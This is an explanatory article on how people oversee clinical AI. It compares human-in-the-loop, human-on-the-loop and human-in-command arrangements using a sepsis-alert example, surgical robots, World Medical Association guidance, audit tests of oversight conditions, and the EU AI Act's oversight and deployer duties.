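# Human-in-command and human-in-the-loop principles for AI in clinical decisions

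## What human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command mean

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command are three ways for people to keep control of an AI system. Hospitals, regulators and medical associations use the terms to describe what a clinician must do when software proposes a diagnosis or treatment, or when a surgical robot carries out a step by itself. A person in the loop must act on each output, usually by approving it, before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches a system that acts without waiting for approval, and can step in. People in command decide whether and how to use the system, and remain able to stop it or do without it. The World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop is a stricter version of human-in-the-loop in which the reviewer must be a licensed physician with final authority.

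### One patient under each arrangement

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international treatment guideline, reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Early antibiotics help, but the signs of sepsis, such as a fast pulse, fever and falling blood pressure, can have many other causes, especially after surgery. Some hospitals therefore use software that continuously monitors electronic health records and issues an alert when the pattern looks like sepsis.

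In a hypothetical case at two in the morning, such a system flags a 70-year-old woman on a surgical ward as possibly septic and proposes a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which acts against many kinds of bacteria.

With a human in the loop, the AI's proposal sits in the patient's record as an unsigned order. The doctor on call opens it, examines the patient, and signs, changes or rejects it. The pharmacy sends nothing before she decides. If she is in the operating theatre for the next hour, the patient has to wait until she is out.

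With a human on the loop, the system orders an antibiotic itself. The order appears on the doctor's dashboard, and she has perhaps fifteen minutes to cancel it before a nurse gives the drug. If she is in theatre and misses the order, the patient gets the antibiotic whether or not it is the right treatment.

With humans in command, much of the work happened months earlier. The hospital's physicians, pharmacists and managers decided whether to adopt the system, tested it on their own patients, chose the wards and the alert threshold, and decided whether the software could order antibiotics or only propose them. They also gave someone the power to switch it off. On the night, the doctor can disregard the flag, and if the system goes down, the ward staff still know how to look for sepsis. A hospital in command could choose either of the other two arrangements for this task, or neither.

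How long the patient can safely wait depends on how sick she is. According to Tactical Medicine's *Prehospital Sepsis in 2026*, the guideline recommends antibiotics ideally within one hour when sepsis is probable or definite. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, clinicians should investigate quickly and, if the concern persists, treat within three hours. *Integrating Precision Sepsis Risk Stratification Into Systems-Based Antimicrobial Stewardship* describes a multicentre study in which antibiotics were strongly associated with survival in the highest-risk patients, while modest delays were not linked to extra deaths in low-risk patients. There is therefore probably time for a doctor to review the case of the woman on the surgical ward first, but there may not be time to wait for a doctor who is stuck in theatre when a patient has probable sepsis.

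Accuracy matters as much as time. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that independent validation of the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model found a positive predictive value of 12% (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis) and a sensitivity of 33% (the share of septic patients whom the model flagged). About 88 of every 100 flags therefore concern patients without sepsis. A doctor on the loop would have to cancel 88 needless antibiotic orders, while a doctor in the loop would have to reject 88 proposals and still recognise the 12 good ones. About 67 of every 100 septic patients get no flag at all. Neither arrangement helps them, because both give the doctor power only over the system's orders or proposals. Those patients depend on ward staff continuing to look for sepsis themselves, and the humans in command are responsible for making sure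 that staff do so.

Other systems have done better. In a study of TREWS covering more than 590,000 patient encounters, Adams and colleagues found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* reports that the system was also associated with a 1.85-hour shorter median time to the first antibiotic order. These are associations, and clinicians may well have responded fastest for the patients they could help most. Clinicians also had to pick up and act on the alerts, so the figures provide little evidence of what would happen if the software ordered the drug alone.

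### Where the definitions come from

"Human-in-command" entered European policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society groups. The EESC adopted its opinion *Artificial Intelligence*, for which the Dutch member Catelijne Muller was rapporteur, on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. It recommended an approach in which machines remain machines and people can keep control over them at all times.

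Muller said explicitly that this meant more than technical control. In the EESC's press release she argued that people should also be in command of "if, when and how AI is used", and she gave medical decisions as an example of what people must choose whether to hand over. The opinion calls on policymakers to determine which decisions AI may take and when a human must intervene. It uses "human-in-command" again in a passage about work, which says that employees should take part in developing the systems they will work beside and should keep enough autonomy and control over their jobs. In a hospital, this second sense applies to nurses and junior doctors as well as to the committee that signs the contract.

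Two years later a group of experts that the European Commission had convened set the three terms side by side. The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, and listed the three approaches as ways to achieve human oversight. The guidelines define them as follows:

- Human-in-the-loop is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which in many cases is "neither possible nor desirable".
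- Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation.
- Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. That can include deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion its users have, or making sure that they can override it.

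The guidelines add that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

All three definitions describe what people *can* do, whether or not they do it. A doctor who could open every antibiotic order but never does would still meet the literal definition of human-in-the-loop, which is one reason later writers have defined the term more strictly.

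The remark that intervention can be "neither possible nor desirable" matters a good deal in medicine. Intervention is sometimes impossible because of volume or speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve each action when an AI agent plans and acts across a long task. Intervention can also be undesirable because, according to the same work, in-the-loop control is the strongest but slowest form of control and turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases.

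Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes a firmer position in its non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act. It acknowledges the problem of volume but still usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. In its example of a smart insulin pump, the system proposes the next dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient refills the pump and takes it. This works because the doctor has time to review each dose. If the pump recalculated the dose every few minutes, the doctor would not have time, and the 2019 remark would fully apply.

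### Supervised autonomy

In supervised autonomy, a machine carries out a defined task while a named clinician watches and can pause it or take over. The term is used in surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, for example, applies it to experimental robots that stitch soft tissue. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* describes a similar arrangement, called "task autonomy", as one level on a scale of surgical autonomy. At this level, the surgeon selects a specific task and supplies the information for it, and the robot then executes preprogrammed actions without the surgeon's continuous control.

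Supervised autonomy is a narrow kind of human-on-the-loop in which one identifiable clinician watches a task from beginning to end as it happens. Chen's *Beyond "Human in the Loop"* nearly equates the two, describing human-on-the-loop in healthcare as supervised autonomy with the capability to intervene. The distinction is useful because human-on-the-loop can also mean a doctor watching forty patients on a dashboard, with a system that runs all year.

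The clinician supervising a system was often in the loop a few minutes earlier. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review of operating-room technology, gives the example of orthopaedic robots that mill bone to make room for an implant. The surgeon first validates the plan and registers the anatomy, which means matching the plan to the patient's bone. The robot then cuts under supervision. It cannot start until the surgeon has approved the plan, but once it starts, it continues unless the surgeon stops it.

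### Authors use the labels differently

Sources define these three terms differently. AESIA's guide has two sets of definitions. An early passage closely follows the 2019 wording, while a later one defines human-in-the-loop as review before the action and human-on-the-loop as review after it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) also uses human-on-the-loop for a system that acts first and has staff review flagged or sampled cases later. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves human-on-the-loop for low-risk systems, a limit that is not in the 2019 definition.

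Human-in-command is also used inconsistently. *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, a study of AI in personnel management, ranks human-in-the-loop as a low level of oversight and human-in-command as a high one. Its expert group preferred human-in-command, but one expert explained the choice by saying a human should be able to overrule the system "in every step", which is much closer to human-in-the-loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses another name, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

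Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two terms most clearly, by asking what the process does without the person. If it cannot produce a decision, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it produces one by default and the person can only prevent or change it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine, and a window for a veto is a switch. They point out that a well-known automation scale from 2000 puts these two arrangements one step apart, as if they differed only slightly in the amount of automation, when the human's role is different in kind.

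Their test also shows that a label applies to a particular decision. In the on-the-loop version of the sepsis case, the doctor is a switch for the prescription, while the nurse who has to give the drug is a gate for its administration. Calling the whole ward "human-in-the-loop" because of the nurse would hide that nobody had to approve the choice of drug.

Baum and Laux also argue that true oversight is always human-on-the-loop, since a person who must approve every output is part of the process rather than outside it. The warning is fair, but the terminology would be awkward in a hospital, where most people would say that a doctor who carefully reviews a proposal before signing it is exercising oversight.

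A more radical complaint comes from Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, who would rather drop the loop. They trace the image to the remote control of robots, where there is a real loop: signals come in from sensors and commands go back out to motors. Most decision systems have no such return path, and "human in the loop" then works mainly as reassurance, much as "green" does on a product label. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence for it. That is good advice. But laws, guidelines and hospital policies already use the labels, so the practical course is to keep them and fix what they mean. From here on they have these meanings:

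| Term | Meaning | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person must act on each case, usually by reviewing or approving the AI output, before it takes effect | Nothing happens |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in | The action goes ahead |
| Supervised autonomy | A machine carries out a defined task itself while a named clinician watches and can pause it or take over | The machine finishes the task |
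| Human-in-command | People decide whether, when and how to use a system, and keep the real ability to overrule it, stop it or work without it | It depends on the arrangement they chose |

Someone who first reads about the antibiotic in the next morning's log is auditing, which is worth doing and may prevent the next mistake but cannot undo a dose already given.

### Deciding, having authority and answering for the result

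Even when the terms are fixed, "the doctor stays in charge" can mean that she makes the decision, that she has the authority to decide differently, or that she answers for the decision afterwards. Often only one or two of these are true, as the example of the doctor on call shows, though people tend to assume that all three go together.

The doctor may sign the order without having decided anything. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. The doctor shows it if she signs for the antibiotics the system recommends when her own examination points to a bleed, or if she walks past a patient who is plainly getting worse because the system has raised no alert. The European Data Protection Supervisor argues in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that when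 a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

A doctor may also have reached her own view but lack the authority to act on it. Suppose the hospital demands a written justification each time she rejects a flag, and none when she accepts one. She is formally allowed to reject flags, but on a busy night shift she will do so less often than she should. The *TechDispatch* gives a real example from Polish employment offices, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the algorithm's result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

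The doctor may also be held responsible for an outcome that she neither chose nor could easily have changed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. If the woman on the surgical ward turns out to be severely allergic to the antibiotic, her record will show the doctor's name on the order, but not the names of the people who set the alert threshold and made refusing a flag slower than accepting it.

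## What human-in-command requires that human-in-the-loop does not

The doctor who signed the antibiotic order was in the loop, since the pharmacy would have sent nothing without her signature. But the signature does not show whether she had time to examine the patient, knew how often the software is wrong, or could have refused without getting into trouble. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) base a proposal for heart surgery on this difference. They argue that a clinician who has to click "accept" but lacks the time, information or authority to challenge the system "is not exercising meaningful oversight". They say hospitals should aim instead for human-in-command, meaning that the clinical team keeps the competence and practical means to understand, question and override the system and, when necessary, carry on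 safely without it.

Of the abilities that human-in-command requires, being able to continue without the system goes furthest beyond review. A surgeon might have ample time to study a recommendation and full authority to reject it, and still be in trouble if a robot fails halfway through a valve repair and she has not opened a chest in three years. Velicki and colleagues call the erosion of manual skill by AI a plausible but undemonstrated hazard in cardiac surgery. They propose their framework in a narrative review and report no trial of it.

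### Six safeguards for a surgical team

Suppose a heart surgery unit wants to use a model that predicts which patients will suffer kidney injury after an operation. Under the first safeguard, the unit writes down which decision the model should inform, for which patients, at what point, and who may use it. It also needs a validation plan that covers overall accuracy, calibration (whether about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk suffer the injury), results in different groups of patients, and whether the model improves on what the unit already does. A newer model may not be better. Velicki and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of models that predict death after cardiac surgery, in which machine learning had no statistically significant advantage over logistic regression, a much older statistical method. A unit that finds the same with its own patients can reasonably decide not to buy the model.

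The second safeguard is to preserve unaided competence, the ability to decide or operate safely without the system. A log of completed operations is poor evidence of this, because software may have helped with every one. Velicki and colleagues therefore want periodic assessments of manual technique, crisis management, conversion to open surgery and decision-making with the algorithm switched off. The third safeguard is training for failure. Simulations should expose trainees to wrong outputs, corrupted data and systems that stop working, as well as cases in which the algorithm disagrees with what they find in the patient's chest.

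Two more safeguards concern how surgeons learn. Some software now scores trainees from operative video or by tracking their hands. Velicki and colleagues would use the scores only as feedback, not to decide who qualifies, until there is evidence that they are valid and fair across hospitals, since even the camera angle might affect them. They would also keep experienced surgeons as mentors. Software may flag that a trainee's instruments travelled unusually far, but a mentor has to work out whether the technique was poor or the anatomy was difficult. Training matters for command because today's trainees will have to overrule these systems in ten years, and they are unlikely to do it well if software has both taught and certified them.

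The sixth safeguard is a governance group that includes surgeons, anaesthesiologists, nurses, perfusionists (who run the heart-lung machine), educators, data scientists, security specialists, patients and hospital leaders. Before the system goes live, the hospital should decide who reviews its performance, who responds to an alert, and how staff record disagreements with the system.

None of the six calls for a surgeon to approve every output, although a table in the same article does call for "meaningful review". They also barely address time, even though lack of time is one of the main problems with review by the clinician who clicks "accept". A unit could adopt all six and still give its surgeons only forty seconds for each recommendation.

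### Four conditions and how to test them

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen pay more attention to the reviewer's working conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions for human judgment to protect patients. Clinicians must know the system (epistemic capacity), have enough time to assess its output (cognitive space), have the authority to challenge it (decisional authority), and be able to intervene in practice (intervention effectiveness). The formal names in parentheses come from Yu (2026), *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*. According to Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, the conditions depend on one another, so oversight is inadequate if even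 one is missing.

Van de Sande and his co-authors want hospitals to build these conditions in at every stage, from procurement to decommissioning. The tests below are one way for an auditor to measure whether a hospital has done so, and they draw partly on proposals by other authors.

| Condition | Test | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | In a simulation, mix wrong recommendations with right ones, and leave out some that the system should have made | Clinicians accept wrong recommendations about as often as right ones, or overlook the patients the system left out |
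| Time | Measure how long a proper review takes, multiply by the number of outputs in a shift, and compare the result with the time staff have | The reviews do not fit into the shift, or logs show approvals within seconds |
| Authority | Follow recent overrides to see what happened to the people who made them, and compare the steps for refusing with the steps for accepting | Refusing takes permission or paperwork that accepting does not, or staff expect punishment for it |
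| Ability to intervene | In an unannounced drill, have staff stop the system and continue care without it | The stop comes too late to matter, nobody knows who may order it, or care stalls |

The knowledge test follows *From model failure to system harm*, which recommends testing how staff respond when advice is wrong and when testers deliberately withhold it. Withholding advice matters because a system can fail mostly by not raising alerts, as the Epic sepsis model did when it missed two thirds of septic patients. A written quiz, though cheaper, would not catch a doctor who knows that a model performs badly after surgery but still approves its recommendation at two in the morning. The doctor also needs the facts of the case, and Atiku and colleagues ask whether the responsible person can access the records, observations and reasoning that the judgment requires. For AI agents, *Healthcare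 Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that clinicians may also need to know what an agent has already done, what it will do next, and what would make it stop.

For the time test, suppose a proper check of a sepsis flag takes six minutes and the system raises forty flags a night. The checks would take four hours of the doctor's shift. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the intensive care nurse Elven Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams. Atiku and colleagues raise a related worry, that hospitals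 will give staff more work because AI is expected to save time, even though staff still have to do the checking. Their evidence is thin because it comes from Reddit discussions, and only two threads linked the prediction to AI. But any hospital could measure the checking work before it counts the time saved.

Authority is harder to judge from documents. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure who set off a sepsis alert when she arrived. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, so her kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and stepped in.

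Hart's objection succeeded partly because a physician happened to be close enough to hear it. An auditor should look for something more dependable. This does not require giving every nurse the final decision, since Atiku and colleagues count an effective escalation route as adequate authority.

How hard it is for a doctor to reject an AI tool's advice also matters. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, but rejecting it means documenting the reasons for not doing a biopsy, reassuring the patient, and risking liability if the nodule turns out to be cancerous. A hospital cannot remove the fear of missing a cancer, but it can ask for the same short note whether the doctor accepts or rejects the flag.

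A clinician can have knowledge, time and authority and still be unable to intervene. The doctor who was in theatre during the fifteen-minute window to cancel an antibiotic had the authority to cancel it but could not get to the screen. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* makes the same point about AI agents in general: an override does not guarantee control once it is too late to correct the action. It proposes that an agent should automatically lose some permissions when the margin for correction shrinks, until a person renews them. The system then waits if the doctor is busy. The drill should also continue after the system stops, because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues, oversight is meaningful only if the clinician can proceed safely when the system is unavailable.

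Auditors could also be too quick to find fault. Atiku and colleagues count a shortfall as failed oversight only if it prevented someone from detecting a problem, correcting it or passing it on. An AI error, a complaint about workload or a professional disagreement is not sufficient evidence on its own.

### Why review can become symbolic

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions sees only her own patients. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make this point as part of a broader criticism in a June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint. They argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection, according to the summary in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), from the global health information network HIFA.

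They give three connected reasons. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an algorithm's output, which is roughly the problem that the tests of time and authority address. AI can also amplify existing inequities on a larger scale than any single prejudiced doctor could. And some harms are "intersectional", meaning they fall on people with a particular combination of characteristics, and these go unnoticed under oversight that assumes one neutral reviewer.

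Suppose a model underestimates risk in elderly women who speak little of the local language. A doctor might see two such patients a month, and each recommendation could look defensible. Only someone who compares outcomes across hundreds of patients would notice the pattern, and noticing it would do little good unless that person could also get the model suspended. This is a strong argument for human-in-command, because people who review individual cases cannot provide this safeguard.

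Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving community-owned bodies the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The community bodies go well beyond the governance group in Velicki's framework, where patients sit alongside hospital management. Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that in countries where clinicians have extraordinarily large patient loads, oversight that assumes someone is always available is unrealistic and may even increase risk. In a clinic with one doctor, a compulsory sign-off means that either patients wait or the doctor signs without checking.

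The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports law professor W. Nicholson Price II's view that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this practice makes clinicians the final guarantors of a system's safety when they already have little time or attention to spare.

Experiments on automation bias are a better guide than these arguments to how often reviewers miss a wrong recommendation. "Symbolic" is a fair description of a process that depends on every nurse being as stubborn as Hart, but it is too strong for a case like his, in which a nurse at the bedside noticed something missing from the alert.

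### The World Medical Association's statement

The World Medical Association (WMA), the international federation of national medical associations, has much more confidence in the individual reviewer, provided that the reviewer is a physician. Its General Assembly adopted the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) in Porto that October. The WMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should support human judgment, not replace it.

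Its central principle is physician-in-the-loop, which requires a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review all AI outputs before they shape clinical care and to retain final authority over them. In a multidisciplinary team, the other licensed professionals must be adequately consulted, but the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility. Under this rule, the sepsis flag in Hart's emergency department could not have led to an order for fluids until a physician had reviewed it. The rule would also have given Hart, who spotted the catheter, only a right to be consulted.

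According to the statement, final responsibility for diagnosis, indication (the judgment that a treatment is warranted) and therapy "must always lie with the physician", but developers, physicians and healthcare organisations should share legal liability in proportion to their roles in design, deployment and use. These positions are compatible if the physician answers to the patient for the decision while the law divides the cost of any harm among those who contributed to it. But the statement does not make this distinction explicit, and a lawyer suing a doctor could quote the sentence about final responsibility.

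Many of the other recommendations are closer to human-in-command. Physicians should take part in decisions about a technology from the outset, and they and their patients should have ways to question or override its recommendations. Patients should be able to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment where feasible. Healthcare organisations should validate systems in real conditions, monitor them after deployment and track how their recommendations relate to final decisions. They should also use simulation, periodic skills maintenance and written procedures for failures to keep clinicians able to do essential tasks without AI.

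Two further provisions protect the power to refuse. A physician's licence, participation or reimbursement should not depend on using AI, and organisations should not use data about clinicians' work to penalise them. Otherwise, they could easily use a log of overrides to find and discipline the doctors who disagree with the AI most often.

The statement is inconsistent about whether a physician must review every AI output. The preamble allows AI to perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, though always under human accountability, but the definition of physician-in-the-loop requires review of all outputs before they shape care. An insulin pump that recalculates the dose every few minutes shapes care each time without a physician's prior review, so the definition appears to forbid it even though the preamble appears to allow it.

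One way to reconcile them is to assume that the independent tasks are administrative. The statement treats administrative systems separately and calls only for "appropriate human oversight" of them. But it also calls for explainability proportional to clinical risk and to "the degree of autonomy granted to the system", which would be odd if clinical systems never had any autonomy. Another way is to count a physician's advance approval of the pump and its dose limits as the review. That is workable, but it requires a very loose reading of "all AI outputs".

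The World Medical Association's press release, *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*, is easier to reconcile with the preamble because it says that the physician retains "ultimate authority" over outputs that influence care and does not mention reviewing each one beforehand. A physician can have authority over a pump whose records she checks once a week. The preamble and the press release are therefore compatible with human-in-command, but the definition requires human-in-the-loop. A hospital that adopts the statement as policy will have to specify which tasks, if any, are exempt from prior review and who agreed to the exemption.

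### In the loop, in command, both or neither

A person can be in the loop for a system whether or not people are in command of it, which gives four combinations:

| | People are in command | People are not in command |
|---|---|---|
| **A person is in the loop** | Nurses assess each alert from a wearable monitor during a pilot, and the hospital then decides not to adopt it | A nurse draws blood after a sepsis alert against her own judgment, because she believes she may not refuse |
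| **Nobody is in the loop** | A device adjusts a patient's oxygen within limits that the intensive care team set and tested, and nurses can take over by hand | Software reorders the queue in an emergency department, and the staff on shift can neither explain the new order nor undo it |

Both cases in the top row come from Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California. Scientific American reports that the hospital tested the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Its alerts had no effect until a nurse acted on them. Beebe found them vague and says nurses were faster at noticing when the sickest patients got worse. The hospital had kept its existing monitors running, so staff could still work without the device. The hospital was also free to reject the device, and did so after about a year because the alerts offered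 no clear advantage. Even so, Beebe felt that nurses who asked questions had come across as resistant to technology.

By contrast, overriding the sepsis alert would have required a physician's approval, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, and Beebe said she could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test was negative. UC Davis replied that such protocols are recommended but not required, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care. If that was the policy, Beebe could not rely on it at the bedside, and an auditor who read only the policy would have misclassified this case.

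The cases in the bottom row are hypothetical, although Scientific American mentions systems that can adjust oxygen or reorder a triage queue with little human input. Nobody approves each oxygen adjustment, but the nurses beside that device have more power to refuse than Beebe had with the sepsis alert. Unlike human-in-the-loop, human-in-command requires that people really be able to say no, but it does not require them to look at every case.

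People in command may let a system act without case-by-case review, but they have to choose the tasks for which it does so and be able to justify that choice. *Balancing Innovation and Control* accepts that human oversight of every output is not always practical or necessary, but still recommends a human in the loop for high-stakes uses such as diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* would let hospitals audit some administrative tasks afterwards, but would put stronger controls before diagnostic and therapeutic decisions.

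The grid also shows why adding an approval step is often a poor remedy. If the emergency department required a nurse to approve every change to the queue, the software would move up a row, but it would stay in the right-hand column as long as the nurse could not tell whether a change was sensible and had no time to find out.

### Whether "command" is too vague to enforce

A regulator might still prefer to require a physician's signature on each output, because a crude rule that inspectors can enforce may protect patients better than a good one they cannot. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a named physician approved each output. Human-in-command is harder to check because it is a matter of degree and involves many people over many months. Any hospital can claim to have it, and authors use the term in different ways.

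A signature proves only that someone signed. *Beyond Automation* warns that automation bias can turn a clinician from an independent evaluator into someone who merely confirms the machine's output, and the record would look the same in both cases. The four tests can distinguish the two cases because they show how many planted errors the staff caught, how many minutes they had for each review, what happened to the last twenty people who refused, and how long it took to switch the system off. Before running the tests, institutions should specify, as *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends, who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when, with what information and authority, and how they document the review. An inspector can then compare what happens on the ward with the hospital's own description. Yu argues that a safeguard has to work "under the conditions in which it must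 protect the patient", which is a good reason to run the tests on a night shift rather than at a demonstration.

The tests are still partly vague because they need thresholds, such as whether staff should catch 80% or 95% of planted errors. An auditor also can't add the results up into a single score. Atiku and colleagues say that the elements of their own, similar diagnosis are not assumed to be additive, and it is hard to see how generous review time could make up for a rule against refusing. The tests are therefore better at showing that command is absent than at proving that it is present, which may be enough for enforcement. For example, an inspector who finds that nobody on the night shift can turn a system off can order the hospital to fix it without a complete definition of command.

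A ward could also pass all four tests even if nobody who works there had any say in buying the system. To check that part of command, an auditor would have to ask who can suspend the system and on what grounds, and whether the hospital has ever turned a system down, as UC Davis did with the BioButton.

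## What law and regulators require of clinical oversight

The European Union has written the most detailed rules on how people must oversee medical AI. Its AI Act places duties on the company that makes a system (the "provider") and the hospital that uses it (the "deployer"), although for medical devices these duties start only in August 2028. The United States has no equivalent. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software counts as a medical device, based largely on whether a clinician can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. Italy and several US states have also passed laws on who makes the final decision.

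### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need certification from an independent body. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table applies them to the doctor on call and her sepsis software. The Act doesn't use the terms in the last column, so the matching is a matter of judgment.

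| Point | The overseer must be able to | On the surgical ward | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows the model misses many septic patients, and somebody notices if the alerts stop | Human-in-command |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She examines the patient before she signs | Human-in-the-loop |
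| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 8 means an 8% risk or 8 out of 10 | Human-in-the-loop |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She rejects the flag, or leaves the tool off for a patient it was not built for | Human-in-command |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops the software from ordering drugs, and treatment already under way continues | Human-on-the-loop and human-in-command |

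Points (b) and (c) are written for a person who is about to act on a system's output. The warning about automation bias applies especially to systems whose recommendations people use to make decisions. Point (d) is close to the 2019 definition of human-in-command. Point (e) matters most when a system acts by itself.

None of the five requires a person to approve each output. The next paragraph of Article 14 does contain such a rule, but only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. For medical systems, oversight need only be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a device that adjusts a patient's oxygen within tested limits could comply without a human in the loop.

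Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, read the Act more strictly, arguing that it does not allow decision-support systems to work fully autonomously and that physicians must have an oversight role. This fairly describes the Act's general direction, but Article 14 refers only to "natural persons", so a trained nurse could be the overseer. The World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule would not allow that.

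Article 14 also does not require the overseer to have enough time or staff to be able to carry on without the system after they press stop, though human-in-command needs both.

### What the hospital must do

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys an AI system must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the four conditions for meaningful oversight in the previous section, except that time is again missing unless "support" includes it. The hospital may otherwise organise its own staff and resources as it chooses.

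That freedom could leave the duty requiring very little. Giorgetti and her co-authors imagine a clinic that replaces full assessments with checks of an AI system's outputs, then gives its physicians more patients because checking is quicker. Each physician could be competent, trained and authorised to disagree, yet too rushed to do more than approve. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that Article 14 gives no detailed guidance on how to make oversight effective.

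The one way the Act could protect review time is through the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the hospital to follow them. If a provider wrote that a specialist must review each recommendation for six minutes, a hospital that allowed forty seconds would have difficulty claiming that it complied. But providers have little commercial reason to write this, since it would make the system harder to sell.

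Several other duties in Article 26 belong to human-in-command, because they fall on the institution and not on the clinician at the bedside:

- The hospital must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger patients, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.
- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, which is long enough for an inspector to find a run of approvals made within seconds.
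- As an employer, it must tell affected workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work. It does not have to ask for their agreement, so this falls well short of the part in development that the European Economic and Social Committee wanted for workers in 2017.

The 2026 amendments weakened a more general training duty. All providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. High-risk systems must still have trained overseers.

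### When the duties start for medical devices

These rules do not yet bind a hospital that uses an AI medical device. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, including medical devices. They apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients.

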